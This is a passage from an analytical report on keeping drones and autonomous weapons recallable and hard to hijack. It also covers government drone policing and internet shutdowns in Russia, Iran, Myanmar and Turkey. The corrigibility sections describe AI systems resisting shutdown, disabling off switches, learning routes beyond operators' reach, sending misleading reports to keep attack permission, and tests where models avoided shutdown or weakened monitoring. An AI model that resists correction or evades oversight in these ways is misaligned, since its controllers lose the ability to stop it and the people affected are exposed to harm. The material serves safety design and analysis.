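A reviewer should ask how the limits have changed over time as well as what they are now. If commanders have widened the area in most missions, the original boundary did little to restrict them. A second person should have to approve any loosening of the limits, as with the list of target types. Any channel that lets an operator tighten the limits in flight could also let an impostor loosen them, unless the drone authenticates the change.

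### Outside armed conflict

The Geneva talks concern weapons in armed conflict. The CCW excludes riots and other internal disturbances short of armed conflict, so even a strong protocol would not cover most policing. A government could accept strict limits on its army's drones and set none for the drones its police fly over a demonstration.

Human Rights Watch wanted the experts to refer to human rights law, which applies to policing. It welcomed the 1 September draft's reference to "applicable international law" because this was broad enough to include human rights. When the chair presented the adopted report, he spoke more narrowly of "international law applicable in armed conflict".

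The report's description of an autonomous weapon further narrows what the report covers. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The adopted description, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, refers to attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A drone that could only fire tear gas or rubber bullets might fall outside that description, even if it selected its own targets. Limits on such machines would have to come from national law, which the government that deploys them may be able to rewrite.

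## Keeping a machine open to recall but closed to impostors

Limits set before launch can't cover everything that happens afterwards. A ceasefire may start while drones are in the air, or the intelligence behind an attack may turn out to be wrong. The controller then needs a channel to stop or redirect them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. By that definition, a controller who can launch a drone but can't recall it gives up some control at launch.

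An impostor may be able to use the same channel that a machine's controller uses to recall it. This creates a conflict between corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let its rightful controller correct it or shut it down, and robustness, its ability to keep to its task despite interference. If a drone obeys every stop order, its owner can recall it easily, but an enemy can also disable it with a radio message. Making the drone ignore all orders after launch would protect it from impostors but prevent its owner from recalling it.

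### How far to trust a stop order

Suppose an army flies 10,000 missions. The controller sends a genuine stop order in 2 per cent of them, and the enemy sends a forged one in another 10 per cent. The drones receive 1,200 stop orders, of which 200 are genuine. If a drone can't check where a stop order comes from, there is only a one in six chance that the order is genuine.

Obeying may still make sense. Let B again be the gain from a right attack and H the harm from a wrong one, and suppose the controller sends stop orders only to prevent wrong attacks. If the drones obey every order, the army loses 1,000 right attacks, worth 1,000B. If they ignore every order, 200 wrong attacks go ahead. If H is nine times B, those attacks do 1,800B of harm, so obeying is better. But the enemy decides how many orders to forge. If it forges a stop order in half of all missions, the army loses 5,000B by obeying,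 and the controller does better by closing the channel. So without authentication, an enemy can make even a careful controller give up recall.

Now suppose the drones check a cryptographic code, and only one forged order in 1,000 passes. The drones then accept 200 genuine orders and one forgery, so about 99.5 per cent of accepted orders are genuine. Even if the enemy forges orders in half of all missions, that share falls only to 97.6 per cent.

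Authentication doesn't help if the enemy has stolen a key. If the enemy holds a working key during 1 per cent of the missions, about ten more forged orders get through, and the share of accepted orders that are genuine drops to about 95 per cent. That average understates the danger, because a patient enemy would save the key for the day of a major attack and stop every drone that accepts it.

A coerced controller is even harder to guard against. An officer acting under threat, or a faction that has seized the headquarters, can send orders with a valid code. Checking the code confirms which key produced the order, but not whether the person holding the key was free to refuse.

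Finally, some orders never arrive. If jamming blocks half of the 200 genuine stop orders, 100 wrong attacks go ahead. The resulting loss is 900B, compared with B from the single forged order that gets past the check.

### Why a capable machine might resist correction

In these calculations, a drone obeys any order that reaches it and passes the check. AI researchers have also studied machines that might receive a valid order and act to avoid obeying it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system accepts attempts to change it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure people can also correct any new systems it builds.

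A machine built to pursue a goal can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, which is an obstacle to recall. This is true even if the machine has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

Soares and colleagues show that rewarding a machine for shutting down when someone presses a button can give it an incentive to prevent the press or to cause it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the machine's expected score for finishing its task is 10 points. If shutting down on command earns 2 points, the machine gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button, and if it earns 15, the machine gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the expected score keeps changing as the machine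 works, so the reward would have to change with it.

One proposed solution adjusts the reward continually, so that the machine always expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues found two flaws in it:

- The machine may press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The adjustment then makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, and the machine builds the arm.
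- The machine has no reason to pass its obedience on. If it writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them respond to the button.

The second flaw would be serious in an AI system that launches and programs drones. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had fully solved even this simplified problem. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

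### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot calculates a 95 per cent chance that the action will gain the person 10 points and a 5 per cent chance that it will lose them 10. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 9.5 if the person always judges correctly, because they allow a good action and stop a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, since a press gives it information it lacked.

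The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9 points, the same as acting at once. If the error rate is higher, the robot does better by bypassing the person. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

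This is worrying for weapons, because overconfident software would give a machine too little reason to defer to its operator. If the software puts the chance of a wrong target at one in 1,000, the same arithmetic favours overriding an operator who errs once in 100 decisions, even if the software's real error rate is far higher. Designers could make the software less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies.

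Forged orders also weaken the robot's reason to defer. In this model, it has reason to defer only if a press of its off switch depends on whether the action is good. A press caused by lightning gives the robot no information about the action, and one caused by an enemy may mislead it. Suppose the person never errs, so that waiting for their decision is worth 9.5 points when there are no forgeries. If an impostor sends a stop order in 10 per cent of missions, waiting is worth 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55 points. Acting at once is worth 9, so the robot would do better to disable its switch. If authentication stops all but one in 1,000 forgeries, waiting is worth almost 9.5 points again, and the robot has reason to obey its owner.

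Later work has questioned how far the result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person can make mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

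Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection. If programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, it might investigate which drugs work best and resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. It would resist because it is uncertain only about the facts, not about the mistaken rule it uses to interpret them. The off-switch game avoids this by making the robot treat a press of the switch as evidence about its real goal, but that helps only if the designers get this part of the system right.

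### Machines that learn from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

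Orseau and Armstrong call a machine safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property because it rates each action by the best that could follow. Another method, Sarsa, lacks it because it rates actions by what actually followed, including the interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this.

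The proofs allow a press of the button to fail some of the time while the machine is still learning, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. The chance that a press works rises towards 100 per cent only as learning continues. That is unacceptable in an armed drone, but a designer can avoid it by finishing the training in simulation and adding a stop function that always works. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy search, another family of learning methods, can easily be made safe in this way.

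In this scheme, the machine's designers decide what counts as an interruption, which could be a digitally signed message, so the machine doesn't have to stop for everyone.

### The shutdown problem and its critics

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to show precisely why shutdown is difficult. He asks how to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley says a machine "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses that outcome, whatever goes on inside the machine.

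Three theorems, each with its own conditions, show how these demands conflict. A machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Machines that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Machines patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. An AI system planning a month-long campaign would therefore have more reason to interfere with its off switch than one steering a single dive.

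In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that gives some weight to what people want may prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful.

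Thornley replies in advance that designers may not manage to build machines that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks such imperfect machines are still very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe despite an emphatic warning. That answer is less reassuring about weapons. Wrongly attacking a bus is far less serious than causing an existential catastrophe, so a machine could ignore an order to stop the attack with much less disregard for human wishes.

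Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which implies that trained machines may avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that a machine is equally likely to learn any goal that would have done well in training. Thorstad replies that machines generalise, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is plausible on the whole, but anyone buying a weapon can test it by sending stop orders in conditions the training didn't include.

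Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train machines to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run. Suppose a machine earns 10 points an hour and will run for either one hour or two. The table shows what happens if it can spend one point to make an early shutdown less likely.

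| | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Score if it runs one hour | Score if it runs two hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 9 | 19 | 18 |

A machine that maximises its average score resists shutdown. A machine trained by Thornley's method allows it, because resisting would score 9 rather than 10 in one case and 19 rather than 20 in the other. Thornley acknowledges that there are exceptions, since a machine might build a factory on top of its off switch just because the site was convenient.

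*Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests of the method on two small language models. In written scenarios, the models could accept a lower score to influence when they were shut down. Training cut the average probability that they did so from 62 to 30 per cent in one model and from 42 to 23 per cent in the other. Both models improved, but the remaining probabilities are much too high for a weapon.

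The method may also reduce performance. Thorstad describes a machine that could collect more coins by extending its run. A machine with no preference about run length takes the longer run only half the time, no matter how many coins it would gain. The tests showed little loss of usefulness, but they compared each machine with the best possible result for the run length it had chosen, so they didn't count losses from choosing a shorter run.

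A drone trained to treat all endings of its run alike could be much less useful as a weapon. It would presumably make no effort to dodge a missile, since a missile ends its run just as a stop order does. Designers could try to limit the training to authorised shutdowns, but the drone would then have to distinguish its controller's orders from enemy interference, which again depends on authentication.

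### A jammed drone has no motive

Most of this theory doesn't apply to the drones now at the front. A jammed drone doesn't follow its orders because they don't arrive, and the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington in 2010 had a software fault. Neither was avoiding correction to achieve a goal. Soares and colleagues write that it is easy to program simple machines to shut down at the press of a button. Problems arise only when a machine is capable enough to consider options such as disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

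Each independent backup, such as a second radio or a separate circuit that disarms the warhead, makes it much less likely that a fault will leave the machine out of control. But a capable machine with a reason to avoid being stopped might search for these backups and defeat every one it could find.

A simple learning machine falls between these cases. Suppose designers train a drone in simulation and give it one point for every hit. On an open route, the link works and simulated operators abort 20 per cent of the attacks. On a route behind hills, the link fails and nobody aborts, but 10 per cent of the drones crash. If all the remaining attacks hit, the drone averages 0.8 points per flight on the open route and 0.9 behind the hills. It therefore learns to fly where its operators can't reach it, without needing any concept of an operator. Safely interruptible training would ignore the aborts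 and value the open route at 1 point per flight, so the drone would choose it. A reviewer should ask how the training scored an aborted attack.

The two problems overlap more as more capable AI directs weapons. An AI system might plan an attack, assign targets to 500 drones and relay the controller's orders to them. It would have a broad goal, information about its own chain of command and perhaps access to the authentication keys. Each drone might obey every valid order while the planning system delayed a stop order or described the situation in a way that discouraged the controller from sending one. Authentication can't prevent this, because the system holds its keys legitimately. In tests, some recent AI models have avoided shutdown or weakened the monitoring they were under, though Thorstad cites a follow-up to one such test in which clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

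This risk is worth planning for, though it has not been established as a cause of runaway weapons. A sensible precaution is to give the controller a way to stop the drones without going through the planning system, and to keep the keys for it where that system can't access them.

### Designs that narrow the conflict

Some rulers may give up recall on purpose to make a threat believable. Controllers who want to keep it can combine three designs.

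| Design | What the machine does if it hears nothing | What a thief with one key can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated stop-only channel | Continues | Stop machines, but not direct them | Jamming can block the stop order |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | Stops attacking when the permission runs out | Keep a machine attacking after its controller wants it to stop | Long jamming ends the mission |
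| Orders that need several people | Follows its lost-link setting | Nothing without more keys | Genuine orders are slower and may fail |

A stop-only channel has its own receiver and its own key, and a valid message on it can only disarm the weapon. A thief with the key could therefore keep the weapon from working when ordered, which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, but could not use the key to make it fire without authorization, which is the "never" side. If the whole force shares one key, the thief could disable all of it. Separate keys for 20 equal groups would limit the loss from one stolen key to a twentieth of the force, but the controller would need to send 20 messages to stop everything.

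Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when ordered to stop. Soares and colleagues note that construction machinery that halts at once may endanger the people nearby. A drone that cuts its motor over a street may endanger the people below, so a stop order should normally disarm the warhead and send the drone somewhere safe.

If a machine may attack only for a fixed time after each valid renewal of its permission, the controller can stop it by not renewing it, even when a stop order would not get through. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and the controller renews it every minute. The machine can then attack for at most ten minutes after the last renewal, and a jammer has to block ten renewals in a row to end the mission. If each renewal has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through, that happens about once in 1,000 ten-minute periods. If jamming blocks 90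 per cent of them, it happens about a third of the time. Shorter permissions let the controller stop the machine sooner but also make it easier for a jammer to end the mission.

Like any other order, each renewal needs a date or number to prevent replay, and the timer shouldn't rely on satellite time. A valid stop order should also cancel any permission that still has time left. Because permission expires, a capable AI can no longer continue just by avoiding a stop order. This gives it a new incentive to obtain the next renewal, which it might do by sending its controller misleading reports. The people who renew the permission therefore need some information that doesn't come from the system.

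Requiring several people for an order protects against theft and coercion. Suppose each key holder is reachable 95 per cent of the time, and an impostor has a 1 per cent chance of controlling any particular holder or key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Who must approve | Chance that a genuine order goes out | Chance that an impostor can send one |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 95% | 1% |
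| Both of two people | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |

Requiring approval from any two of three people is better than relying on one named person, both for allowing recall and for keeping out impostors. The best rule depends on what the order does. A false order to attack or to widen the limits can kill people, so it should need at least two approvals. A false stop order usually only ruins a mission, so a cautious controller might let any one of the three send it. The chances that each person is unreachable or compromised are not independent if all three sit in the same bunker or answer to the same colonel, so they should work in different places and under different superiors.

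Commanders can test the arrangement in exercises by sending genuine stop orders without warning while friendly jammers are running, and by having a separate team send forged ones. They should record how many genuine orders failed, how many forgeries worked, and the longest delay between the decision to stop and the last moment at which any machine could still have attacked. With expiring permission, the controller knows before launch how long that delay can be at most. With only a stop channel, a jammed machine can keep attacking until it runs out of fuel or ammunition or reaches a preset limit.

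## Whether the link is a weakness when a government polices its own population

A government that flies drones over its own cities usually faces nobody able to break the control link, as an enemy army would try to do on a battlefield, and it also regulates radio use. The link is therefore hardly a weakness against unarmed protesters, though it can be a serious one against armed rebels or a foreign state. People inside the phone companies, ministries and command centres can often cut or misuse it more easily than any outsider.

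### The advantages of ruling the airwaves

A state decides who may transmit on which frequencies. It can reserve some for the police, license phone companies on condition that they give police traffic priority, and outlaw jammers. American law, for example, bars private individuals from selling or using them. A ban won't stop everyone, but a jammer has to transmit to work, so the police can locate it and, on their own territory, arrest the person using it.

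Police drones also fly close to their bases. By the jamming formula, the same jammer in the same place produces a noise-to-signal ratio 100 times lower if the drone is 1 km from the operator's antenna instead of 10 km. Police can put antennas on several rooftops and connect them by cable. If the nearest antenna is 500 metres from the drone, the ratio falls by another factor of four.

A lost link also usually does the police little harm, so they can easily accept a fail-safe default. A drone filming a march, for example, can fly home while officers send up another. An army that loses its link, by contrast, may lose an attack it can't repeat.

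All this assumes that the government controls the sites where its antennas stand and that the people who run its networks cooperate, but either assumption could fail in a serious revolt.

### What police drones and robots do now

Most police drones carry cameras and no weapons. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. An officer in an operations room flies the drone from a rooftop to the address, and colleagues on their way can watch the video on their phones. Many American police forces have copied the idea. Some newer drones fly the route by themselves and can use the mobile phone network as their link, but a person still decides where to send them and how to respond to what they show.

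Police have used force by remote control much less often:

- In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. They steered a bomb-disposal robot towards him with an explosive on its arm and set it off.
- In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching towards Delhi.
- Since March 2025, Haiti's government has attacked gangs in the capital with small explosive drones, with help from a private company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater. One attack that September killed at least eight children.

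Drone cameras can also support killing. ACLED, an organisation that counts violent events in conflicts, notes in *The war from the sky* (2025) that Myanmar's army used drones extensively for surveillance when it began killing unarmed protesters in 2021.

As far as public accounts show, people steered or directed the machines in all these cases. Proposals have gone further. In June 2022 the American company Axon announced a drone with a Taser to stop school shootings, but paused the project within days as most of its ethics board resigned. San Francisco's legislators voted in November 2022 to let police robots use deadly force and reversed the decision a week later. Police drones that pick people out of a crowd and use force on them without an operator are still only forecast, though military drones already use some of the necessary software.

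### What each opponent could do

| Opponent | Jamming | False signals or orders | Control of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Rare and local, though a crowd's phones can clog a mobile network | Unlikely if the drones authenticate their orders | None |
| Armed insurgents | Near their own positions, if they can get jammers | Possible against cheap civilian drones | They can destroy masts or seize the land around them |
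| Foreign states | From across a border, or through rebels they supply | Yes, especially false satellite positions | They can hack a network or withhold a service, software or parts |
| Insiders | Rarely needed | They may hold valid keys | They can switch it off or redirect it |

Protesters have mostly attacked the drone and its camera rather than the link. The farmers in Haryana flew kites to entangle the police drones. In Santiago in November 2019, a crowd appeared to bring down a police drone by pointing dozens of lasers at it. Protesters are most likely to disrupt the link by accident. If 100,000 people in a square all try to send video, a police drone on the same mobile network may lose its video feed unless the phone company gives the drone priority.

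A foreign state has more ways to interfere, and some don't require a transmitter. A government that buys its police drones abroad may depend on the manufacturer for updates, spare parts and perhaps a login server. If it uses a foreign satellite network, it also needs the owner's consent, as Ukraine found with Starlink.

Insiders are the hardest to guard against because they have trusted access to the system. Staff at a phone company can stop drones that use its network, but they can't forge authenticated orders. An officer in the command centre with valid keys can both stop the drones and command them.

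### Russia's mobile internet cuts

A government may also damage its own link. If it depends on the public network and shuts that network down to hinder an enemy or silence a crowd, it will lose some of its own communications.

Russia has been testing this on a large scale. *How are we supposed to communicate?* (Pertsev, 2025) dates the start of regular mobile internet shutdowns to May 2025. The official reason is that Ukrainian drones can use SIM cards to communicate or navigate over Russian phone networks. *Russia Counters Ukrainian Drones by Turning Off Russians' Mobile Internet* (The New York Times) describes the cuts as a response to Ukraine's attack on bomber bases on 1 June 2025. By 21 September 2026, 59 Russian regions reported restrictions, according to *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026).

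Mobile internet cuts have disrupted civilian government. When the Belgorod region, on the Ukrainian border, lost mobile internet for the first time in November 2025, the cut surprised even the regional administration. The governor complained that it disrupted the alerts the region relied on. Officials elsewhere told Pertsev that they couldn't reach colleagues working in the field and had postponed decisions because messages arrived hours late. They also said regional security agencies ordered the cuts largely on their own and often didn't warn the administrations.

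In March 2026 the blackouts reached central Moscow and St Petersburg, where residents turned to landlines, pagers and paper maps, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia cuts Duma internet, moves to block Telegram through VPNs* reports that the authorities also cut internet access inside the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, for two days in a row. State purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026). The head of Rostelecom, the state telecoms company, urged Russians to keep a landline phone at home "like a fire extinguisher".

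The cuts also harmed people they were supposed to protect. During a Ukrainian drone attack on a factory in Izhevsk in 2025, no siren sounded and residents couldn't get warnings on Telegram. Three people died and 35 were injured. Antoniuk quotes a Russian digital rights group that blames the missing warnings and points out that the cut had not stopped the drones.

Experts disagree about whether the cuts stop many drones. One told The Insider that the cuts had worked and that Ukraine had no other means of guidance. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation specialist, replied that long-range drones don't rely on mobile internet. The first expert's claim is clearly too strong, since Ukraine also uses satellite links and image-based navigation. The cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Antoniuk that the cuts may hinder some drones, but added that the number of attacks had risen.

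There is much less evidence about the security forces' own communications. The New York Times reported that the cuts stopped mobile data but let voice calls through, and police and troops normally have their own radios. But in September 2026, people in the city of Cheboksary reported losing voice calls too. The documented damage is to the parts of the state that relied on ordinary phones and apps. Police drones that use a commercial mobile network would be vulnerable in the same way.

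A government can try to avoid this by keeping a whitelist of services that continue to work during a shutdown. Russia's whitelist includes the state-backed messaging app MAX and the emergency ministry's app. But Darbinyan says their notifications may still fail, because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list. A police drone could have the same problem if the government whitelisted its control channel but forgot the server that supplies its maps or checks its operator's password. The only reliable way to find such dependencies is to rehearse a shutdown with the drones in the air.

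### Iran's blackout of January 2026

Iran went much further. After protests began on 28 December 2025, the authorities at first slowed or cut the internet only in particular districts, but on 8 January 2026 they cut off almost the whole country. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from public measurements. Ordinary internet traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45.

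The method let the government make exceptions later. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, networks mostly stopped announcing their addresses, so outsiders had no route to them. In 2026, about 98 per cent of Iran's IPv4 internet addresses stayed visible from abroad, but filters at the edge of the national network blocked the traffic. The authorities could then open the filters for chosen services and users. Google Search came back on 18 January, while most of the network was still cut off.

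It is unclear how well the state's own communications worked. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), by a group that monitors Iranian censorship, says privileged "white" SIM cards kept the government's communications resilient. But it also says the authorities cut off those SIM cards, mobile phones, landlines and the National Information Network, Iran's state-run domestic internet. Both statements could be true if the SIM cards were cut off only briefly or partially, or if important officials had other channels. About 3 per cent of Iranian devices still responded to signals from abroad. Aceto and colleagues say this may reflect connections reserved for approved users, such as government bodies, or a measurement error.

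None of this shows how police units communicated with one another or whether they lost any drones. But the government evidently thought it could put down the protests without most of the public network for over a week, which suggests that its forces had other ways to communicate. It could not keep the network off indefinitely. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, domestic services by the 17th and broader access on the 27th. Filterwatch attributes the restoration partly to economic losses estimated at 5 trillion tomans a day, or tens of millions of dollars.

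Starlink was the main link that the government couldn't switch off, because the government didn't own the network. Iranians had smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals, so the authorities jammed the signal. Eikdar, in the news site IranWire, quotes the internet researcher Amir Rashidi as saying that jamming disrupted about 30 per cent of Starlink traffic early on and more than 80 per cent by 10 pm. Disruption was milder in the days that followed, according to a Filterwatch update on 13 January. Some districts of Tehran lost 10 to 40 per cent of their data packets, others lost none, and the service still worked. Security forces also searched for dishes and confiscated them.

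Volunteers used the remaining terminals to connect thousands of people. So even a government with military jammers and control of every domestic operator couldn't fully block a foreign satellite link over its own capital. An opponent controlling drones over such a link would have had a poor connection in parts of Tehran and a usable one elsewhere.

### Jammers on both sides in Myanmar

Myanmar shows how quickly a government's opponents can become a greater threat to its link. When the army seized power in February 2021, it faced unarmed crowds. That December, ACLED recorded the first drone attack by the armed resistance that grew out of those protests. By mid-2025 it had counted more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups and more than 570 by the army. The army's strikes had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. These counts leave out strikes during battles,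 so the real totals are higher.

The resistance began with farm drones and other commercial models, which were easy to buy and to jam. The army was slow to respond, and by 2023 it had bought too few jammers to protect its many outposts. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies drove the army out of much of northern Shan State, probably dropping more than 20,000 bombs from drones, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026).

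The army then obtained better jammers from Russia and China and distributed them widely. ACLED reports that by 2025 almost every major base had a jammer that could block four channels at up to 1,000 metres, while most resistance drones could use only three. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* reports that troops also carried portable jammers. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground.

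Jamming did not always prevent harm. In November 2023 the army jammed a resistance drone carrying a bomb over the town of Muse. The drone crashed into a monastery, destroyed the building and injured a novice monk.

The resistance has tried the same methods against the army, with less success. Its better-organised groups bought commercial jammers, but Arnold writes that they couldn't use them everywhere because the army had superior technology. *In Myanmar's Civil Strife, The Drone War Has Started Fighting Itself*, an NDTV opinion piece from mid-2026, describes resistance groups defending themselves with jammers and, reportedly, interceptor drones. The army treats its own links and navigation as vulnerable. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined army drones that had come down in Kayah State and found navigation modules designed to resist jamming and spoofing, according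 to DroneXL (2025).

Accounts differ on whether the resistance switched to optical fibre. Arnold says it did not, even in 2025. Anshuman Narang (2025), in a monograph for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, says resistance groups adopted fibre-controlled FPV drones to evade the army's jammers. Perhaps a few groups tried them while most did not, since the resistance consists of hundreds of separate organisations with very unequal budgets.

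The army's advantage came mainly from foreign suppliers and owed little to its legal power over the airwaves. In late 2024, China also began blocking drones and parts from reaching the resistance, at the army's request. Legal control of spectrum was of little use in places the army no longer governed. Arnold cites a BBC estimate that by late 2024 the army had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country. A government in that position is fighting a war, and its link to its unmanned forces faces many of the threats that a foreign army would pose.

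### Turkey's failed coup of 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. The plotters had tanks, helicopters and fighter jets, but they struggled to control broadcasting and never controlled the phone networks.

Some of the Turkish coup plotters coordinated over WhatsApp, and the investigative group Bellingcat published their messages in *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016). At 21:56 a colonel wrote that they had seized AKOM, Istanbul's disaster coordination centre. The people there had tried and failed to cut off broadcasting, and urgently wanted Air Force technicians to do it. The group had senior officers, including two brigadiers and eleven colonels according to the analysis carried by the European Press Prize, but it still needed technicians.

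*FETÖ-linked technicians tried to cut satellite TV during coup attempt* (Daily Sabah, 2016) describes something similar at Türksat, the national satellite company. Plotters raided its compound to cut all satellite broadcasts, failed, and had to bring in four technicians. Daily Sabah supports the government and cites unnamed sources, so the details deserve some caution, but the account fits the WhatsApp messages.

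The Japan Times (2016) notes that Turkey had one main television station during the 1980 coup. In 2016 it had hundreds of channels. That year's coup plotters got their announcement onto state television, but around midnight Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call from a journalist's phone and asked people to take to the streets.

The government nearly hindered its own defence. Twitter and Facebook were barely usable that evening because of throttling, which slows a site until people give up. The telecommunications authority had often ordered throttling in earlier crises. At about 1.30 am the government told the authority to stop, according to *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*, and phone companies gave their customers free data. Videos of resistance and of surrendering soldiers then spread widely. Many of those soldiers were conscripts whose officers had told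 them they were going on an exercise.

The article warns against giving social media too much credit, since the plotters' main problem was that few people supported them. The plotters also relied on the mobile network for their own messages, so shutting it down would have hurt them too.

The longer history of the telecommunications authority, which handled both censorship and phone tapping, is better evidence about insiders, because the government spent years having to choose between skill and loyalty in its staff. According to the article, Erdoğan's party had filled the authority almost entirely with followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who were then its allies. When the two sides fell out, the government purged the authority but didn't have enough trusted and qualified people to replace those it had removed, and surveillance probably suffered. The government closed the authority a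 month after the coup attempt, which it blamed on Gülen and which he denied organising.

### From soldiers to technicians

A ruler who replaces soldiers with remotely controlled machines needs fewer people willing to face a crowd, but still needs pilots, network engineers, key holders, mechanics, and the officials and firms that employ them. How much these people limit the ruler depends on whether they can refuse and how easily the ruler can replace them.

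If 100 out of 1,000 soldiers refuse an order, the other 900 can still carry it out, unless the refusal spreads, but a technical system may stop if one person refuses. Suppose it needs four specialists, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an atrocious order. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If the ruler gives each specialist an equally qualified deputy, a post fails only when both refuse, and the chance that any post fails is about 4 per cent. Although deputies help much less if refusals are linked, for example because everyone has seen the same video of a massacre, training four of them is much easier than replacing an army.

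The clearest recent example of a network manager who resisted comes from Iran. In January 2026 the authorities removed Alireza Rafiei, chief executive of Irancell, the country's second-largest mobile operator. According to CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet*, the Iranian news agency Fars said the company had disobeyed orders to restrict the internet. Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the authorities accused him of taking too long to comply. The authorities did not inform MTN, Irancell's South African co-owner.

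Any delay made little difference nationally, because traffic fell close to zero within hours. Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, which can block it without a mobile operator's help. Filterwatch reports that people from the defence sector have since replaced civilian telecoms managers.

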